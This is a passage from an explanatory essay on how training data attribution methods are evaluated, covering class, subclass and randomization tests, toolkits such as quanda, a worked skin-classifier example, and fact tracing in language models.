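In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten interviews and surveyed 31 people with experience developing models. Participants imagined debugging a bird classifier and a system that recommends whether to approve loans. For one wrong prediction from each, they chose which training examples they wanted to see. They could define relevance by the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it more weight, and they could pick one of three measures of that effect. They could ask for one to ten examples.

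Participants had no significant preference for any option, and removal and extra weight each received just under 40% of the choices. They agreed more on the number of examples, with 64% of the choices for ten, the maximum available, and none for one or two. They explained that a group of examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own theory about its cause.

None of these developers considered a single example enough, so the top-*k* version of the class test fits the survey better than the main version. But the survey covered developers looking at known mistakes, and someone deciding whether to accept a label may well be satisfied with one example.

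Agreement in class was not among the themes the researchers identified in either study. Participants who wanted similar examples meant examples with similar features, and the survey didn't offer class as a setting. Nguyen and her co-authors do suggest that future methods could group training examples in ways that make sense to users, such as by true or predicted class. A developer could then look at several groups side by side.

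These studies are too small to show what most users want, and the researchers recruited interviewees from their own network. The studies still cast some doubt on Hanawa and colleagues' focus on end users, because Nguyen and colleagues concluded that training examples were more useful to developers.

### Plausible examples for wrong predictions

If suitable examples make people trust predictions more, they may also increase trust in wrong predictions. When a model classifies a fox as "cat", the class test requires a training example labelled "cat", and an example that looks more like the fox makes the mistake more convincing.

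Whether examples help users depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that without examples, people accept 80% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. Plausible examples raise their trust, so they accept 95% and 80%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the share of predictions that people correctly accept or reject rises from 74% to 80%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the share falls from 68% to 65%. With these acceptance rates, examples help only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time, but people would rate them equally convincing for both models.

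The requirements proposed by Hanawa and colleagues address part of this objection. A metric must depend on the model as well as give plausible explanations, so one that only compares pixels fails even if people like its examples.

This answers the charge of putting persuasion ahead of faithfulness, but it doesn't protect users from wrong predictions, which can also have faithful explanations. Suppose a model labels a fox as a cat, and the explanation is a cat from the training data. If that cat looks nothing like the fox, the example might help people notice the mistake. If the two look alike, which may be why the model confused them, the example is more likely to reassure people that the prediction is right.

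Experiments that measure what people do would help to settle this. Gates and colleagues describe a study by Kenny and Keane in which 184 people saw examples as explanations for a black-box model. The examples mainly affected how people understood the model's misclassifications. Gates and colleagues also describe a study by Warren and co-authors, which measured how well people could predict a system's behaviour and found counterfactual explanations slightly more helpful than causal ones.

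Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Gates and colleagues varied the class of the example offered as the reason for a prediction, and neither tested hidden subclasses. An experiment could test the requirements by showing people the same predictions, some right and some wrong, with either a training example from the same subclass, one from another subclass with the same label, one with a different label, or no example. The examples would have to be equally similar to the input in other respects, because similarity alone affects trust. If Hanawa and colleagues are right, people will reject more of the correct predictions when the example has a different label. If people also reject more of the wrong predictions, examples with a different label have a benefit, even though the class test counts them as failures.

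## How the requirements are applied in practice

Anyone with a trained model and its training data can run the three tests proposed by Hanawa and colleagues without recruiting human participants. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) included all three, along with several others, in *quanda*, an open-source toolkit. It evaluates training-data attribution for models written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

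### The tests in the quanda toolkit

For the class test, the user supplies two sets of labels, one to explain and one to compare with the top example's label. The paper's code example uses the predicted labels for both, as in the original definition. Using the true labels only for the comparison would cap the score at the model's accuracy, which probably happened in the DualView experiments.

For the subclass test, users can merge classes at random or choose which classes to group. Bareeva and colleagues don't mention the restriction to inputs that the model labels correctly, so users may have to apply it themselves. The quanda documentation lists values closer to 0 as better for the randomization test, so purely random scores do well on it.

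None of the three tests has a pass mark, so users have to decide what counts as a failure. In effect, the minimal requirements have become scores for comparing methods.

Bareeva and colleagues also justify the class test with the intuition that training examples of the same class are more likely to help the model decide correctly. This is a claim about causes rather than users' reactions, and the dog on the sofa is a counterexample to it.

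The toolkit's other metrics include the LDS, tests for finding mislabelled examples and shortcuts, and *top-k cardinality*. Top-k cardinality is the number of different training examples that appear in the top *k* for at least one test input, divided by the largest possible number. Influence functions would score 0.10 and relative influence 0.53 on CIFAR10, based on the counts Barshan and colleagues reported. The metric needs no labels and detects methods that return the same few outliers every time. But choosing training images at random would score about 0.63 in the same experiment, so a high score is weak evidence that a method is good.

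To demonstrate the toolkit, Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They merged the cat classes into one class and the dog classes into another, which makes a harder test than merging cats with ships and is closer to what a user would want to know. They also added 200 panda sketches labelled "basketball" to check whether the methods would find them when the model labelled another panda sketch "basketball". They compared representer points, the influence function, TracIn, TRAK and random scores.

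The results are a poor guide to choosing a method. To save time, the researchers used only the last layer's parameters for the influence function and TracIn, and ran TRAK with a single model although it is designed to use several. They acknowledge that both choices made the attributions worse. The comparison didn't include Grad-Cos, but quanda now supports it.

The toolkit also offers ready-made versions of all three tests for three image networks, and of the class and randomization tests for BERT on QNLI. The third test merges labels, and QNLI has only two, so merging them would leave the network nothing to learn.

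### Alibi and Bergson

Alibi, Seldon's library of explanation methods, includes a similarity explainer based on work by Charpiat et al. and Hanawa et al. Seldon's *Similarity explanations for ImageNet* demonstrates it with Grad-Cos on ResNet-50, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The explainer searches 1,000 reference images, 100 from each of ten classes such as snail, beagle and espresso. For each test image, it shows the five most similar reference images and a chart of the average score per class. The average is highest for the image's own class, "as expected", but the demonstration doesn't include a success rate.

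The chart is weak evidence that the explainer works, because the formula for Grad-Cos includes the labels and largely guarantees this result. Seldon also explains the true label instead of the predicted one. The network classified 86% of the 50 test images correctly, so for the other seven the explainer would explain a label that the network didn't predict.

Switching to the predicted label would require reference images for every class that the model might predict. If the network mistook a beagle for a basset hound, for example, no reference image would have the predicted label, so no metric could pass the class test.

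*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for language models with billions of parameters. The library has two built-in evaluations, the LDS and a check of whether the scores retrieve texts that logically imply a given fact. The paper doesn't describe any of the three minimal-requirement tests.

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and compared four methods by retraining the model 400 times. MAGIC, which calculates gradients through the entire training run, had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE scored 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar, a method described below, 0.18. They suggest MAGIC when the exact order of the influential examples matters, as it does for anyone who shows only the most influential one. But MAGIC requires control over the training run, so it can't explain what a model learned before its developers released it.

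### Testing one classifier

Suppose a clinic uses a network that labels skin photographs "benign" or "malignant". The training set contains 20,000 photographs, 90% of them benign. A doctor wants to see a similar past case before accepting a label. The clinic could test a relevance metric as follows.

1. Decide what the examples are for. The doctor wants precedents, so the class and subclass tests apply. A developer who wants to know which photographs to remove should use the LDS instead. This decision costs nothing, but it can reverse the ranking of the metrics.

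2. Fix the label. quanda's *Quickstart* allows explanations of either the true or the predicted label. The doctor needs an explanation of the prediction, so the clinic should use the predicted label throughout, including for the random network in the randomization test. This step is also free.

3. Calculate the chance level. If 90% of the predictions are "benign" too, a random choice has the right label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A metric that always returns the same benign photograph is right in 90%. The clinic should therefore report results for malignant predictions separately, where these two metrics score 10% and 0%. It should also run a raw-pixel metric and compute the chosen metric on an untrained network, which takes one more pass through the data.

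4. Run the randomization test with several random networks, and train a second network from a different starting point. The result depends on which correlation counts as low, and the correlation between the two trained networks provides a standard. It also depends on how much of the network is random. For saliency maps, Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric* randomises only the top 25% of layers by default. The cost is one training run, plus a gradient for every training photograph under each network.

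5. Run the class test and report the success rates for the top example and for all of the top ten. The choice between these can matter a great deal, as the earlier results for the last-layer cosine showed. The trained network's scores from step 4 can be reused, so the test is almost free. With 500 test photographs, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Only about 50 of them will have malignant predictions, for which the margin is 8 points, so the clinic should add more of these.

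6. Run the subclass test on photographs that the network labels correctly. The choice of subclasses affects the result most. If the records contain a diagnosis that the network never saw, such as "mole" or "wart", the clinic can test the network it actually uses at no extra cost. A classifier with more labels and no such records needs a new training run for each way of merging the classes. quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* shows how to set this up.

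7. Plant a known cause. The clinic could add a small square to 30% of the malignant training photographs, retrain the network, and add the square to benign test photographs. If the network then labels one "malignant", the top example should be a marked photograph. The clinic should keep only test photographs whose label changes back when it removes the square, and compare the success rate with 30%, the rate for a random malignant photograph. This costs one training run.

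The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a toolkit that evaluates other kinds of explanation, recommend including a random explanation as a control. This is especially useful here because random scores do very well in step 4 and badly in step 5.

For the clinic, the whole procedure takes two extra training runs, while an LDS with 100 subsets and two networks per subset takes 200 runs, each on half the data. Memory may be the larger problem. If the network has 11 million parameters, the gradients for 20,000 photographs take up about 880 gigabytes. Compressing each gradient to 2,048 numbers by random projection would reduce this to about 160 megabytes but make the scores less exact.

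The quanda developers warn that experiments with the same identifier may reuse each other's saved results. If this happens in the randomization test, the software compares the trained network's ranking with itself, so a correlation of exactly 1 for a gradient metric is more likely to be an error than a real result.

### When the output is a text

A language model that completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" produces words instead of a class, and its training passages have no labels to compare. Researchers have therefore replaced class agreement with other criteria. Some check whether the top passages state the fact that the model produced, and others check whether the passages come from the same task or show the same behaviour.

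Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a language model's training data for passages that state particular facts. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and used a gradient method called TrackStar to rank all 365 million training passages for each of 5,415 facts. A second language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check, about one in eight of its judgments was wrong.

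For 48.5% of the facts, none of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. The researchers don't give a figure for the top passage alone, but we can calculate a limit from their *mean reciprocal rank* of 0.338. A fact contributes 1 to this average if the top passage states it, ½ if the second passage is the first to do so, ⅓ if the third is, and so on. The top passage can therefore state at most 33.8% of the facts, which means it misses at least 66%.

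BM25, a much simpler method, did better. It ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687, and its top ten passages missed only 15.5% of the facts. But BM25 uses no information about the model, so it would fail the randomization test completely, like the raw-pixel metrics that do well on MNIST.

To measure influence, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. They call this a *tail patch*. The average rise was 2.11% for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller experiment with Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while those that TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

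The comparison somewhat favours gradient methods, because the dot product of two gradients estimates the effect of such a step. It also measures what the model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned during training. Still, it suggests that the most influential passage often doesn't state the fact.

Some of these passages may be faithful explanations. When the model answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. A metric that reveals this guess fails the test used in place of the class test, even though it gives the user a reason not to rely on the answer.

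These results are for the correct answers, even where the model gave a different one. For 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, Chang and colleagues also searched for the sources of its actual answers. They found a passage stating the model's answer in 28.5% of these cases, often because that answer was also true. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

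### Shared words and shared behaviour

A test on which BM25 can score best may measure shared vocabulary more than anything about the model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a version of the fact test with less overlap in wording between the query and the evidence. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) likewise call for evaluations that distinguish evidence that supports an answer from text that only shares its topic or words. They tested nine language models on original and altered queries. The best text-retrieval method placed an average of 35.0% of the evidence in its top ten results, compared with 52.2% for a scoring model they developed.

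Jiao and colleagues also test whether attribution methods match examples by behaviour. They mix fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, train a model on the mixture, and check whether a method ranks the unsafe examples as most relevant to other unsafe texts. A harder version adds conversations in which an assistant refuses a toxic request. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but show the opposite behaviour, and the methods did substantially worse when they were included.

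This is a good substitute for the class test because resemblance alone is no longer enough. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on all their tasks, which also include selecting training data. Simple baselines that do no attribution sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods.

When a behaviour has no labelled examples, Quirke and colleagues recommend having the model answer a prompt several times and asking another language model to rate how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. The ratings then determine which gradient to compare with the training examples. An earlier project used this approach to trace *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more generally. Removing the examples it identified reduced the misbehaviour about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

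Style is another possible criterion. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model towards and away from a generated text and measure how the loss on each training example changes. They use this to find sources of both facts and style, but evaluate it by measuring influence, which doesn't show whether a reader would recognise the shared style.

### Why language-model gradients are normalised

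Long gradients distort dot products in language models too, but there, unlike in classifiers of equally sized images, a gradient's length also depends on the length of the input. A text's gradient combines the gradients of its *tokens*, the words or parts of words that the model processes. If each token's gradient has length 1 and the directions are unrelated, the sum over n tokens has a length of about √n, and the average about 1/√n. For texts of 16 and 1,600 tokens, the sums have lengths of about 4 and 40, and the averages about 0.25 and 0.025.

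Chang and colleagues use sums, and without normalisation their method often returned long, irrelevant passages. *LESS* (2024), which selects data for fine-tuning a model on a particular task, uses averages, and its dot products favoured short texts. Models trained on texts chosen by dot product did much worse than models trained on texts chosen by cosine, and sometimes worse than models trained on a random selection. Dividing by the norm of the gradient corrects both biases.

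Normalisation had a large effect on TrackStar. When Chang and colleagues searched the full training data with a plain dot product, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 and the tail patch raised the answer's probability by 0.04%. With the cosine, the figures were 0.252 and 1.95%. The improvement in the tail patch is surprising because normalisation lowers the scores of passages that change the model a lot in general, and some of these could also have raised the answer's probability. The researchers conclude that normalisation mainly removes noise.

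Before the normalisation, TrackStar also divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, and reduces the weight of patterns common to all the queries, such as their standard wording. The last of these three steps raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.252 to 0.338.

The number of candidate passages also matters when comparing results. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues searched 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 when they searched 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this drop partly to the lack of normalisation.

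### Which requirements carry over to language models

The randomization requirement applies unchanged to language models, since a score that ignores the model can't explain its output. The test has to use the same generated text for both models, because the randomized model's own output would be gibberish. The main obstacle is storage. TrackStar's compressed gradients for one model take up 87 terabytes, and the test needs a second set, although a sample of the passages would probably be enough. quanda has no ready-made randomization test for its GPT-2 model, only the tail patch and two measures of whether the retrieved texts state a fact.

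The class requirement needs a substitute, which depends on what the user wants to check. Someone verifying a fact needs a passage that states it, while a developer investigating harmful answers needs examples of the same behaviour.

The subclass requirement has no established substitute yet. In the AirRep experiments described earlier, the source dataset of an instruction was a kind of hidden subclass, since the model wasn't given it as a label. But instructions from the same source often share a topic or format, so a method could identify the source from the wording alone. A closer equivalent would be to train a model on several kinds of harmful answers that look alike and check whether the top-ranked training example is of the same kind as the output. As with classifiers, researchers would first have to show that the model distinguishes between the kinds.
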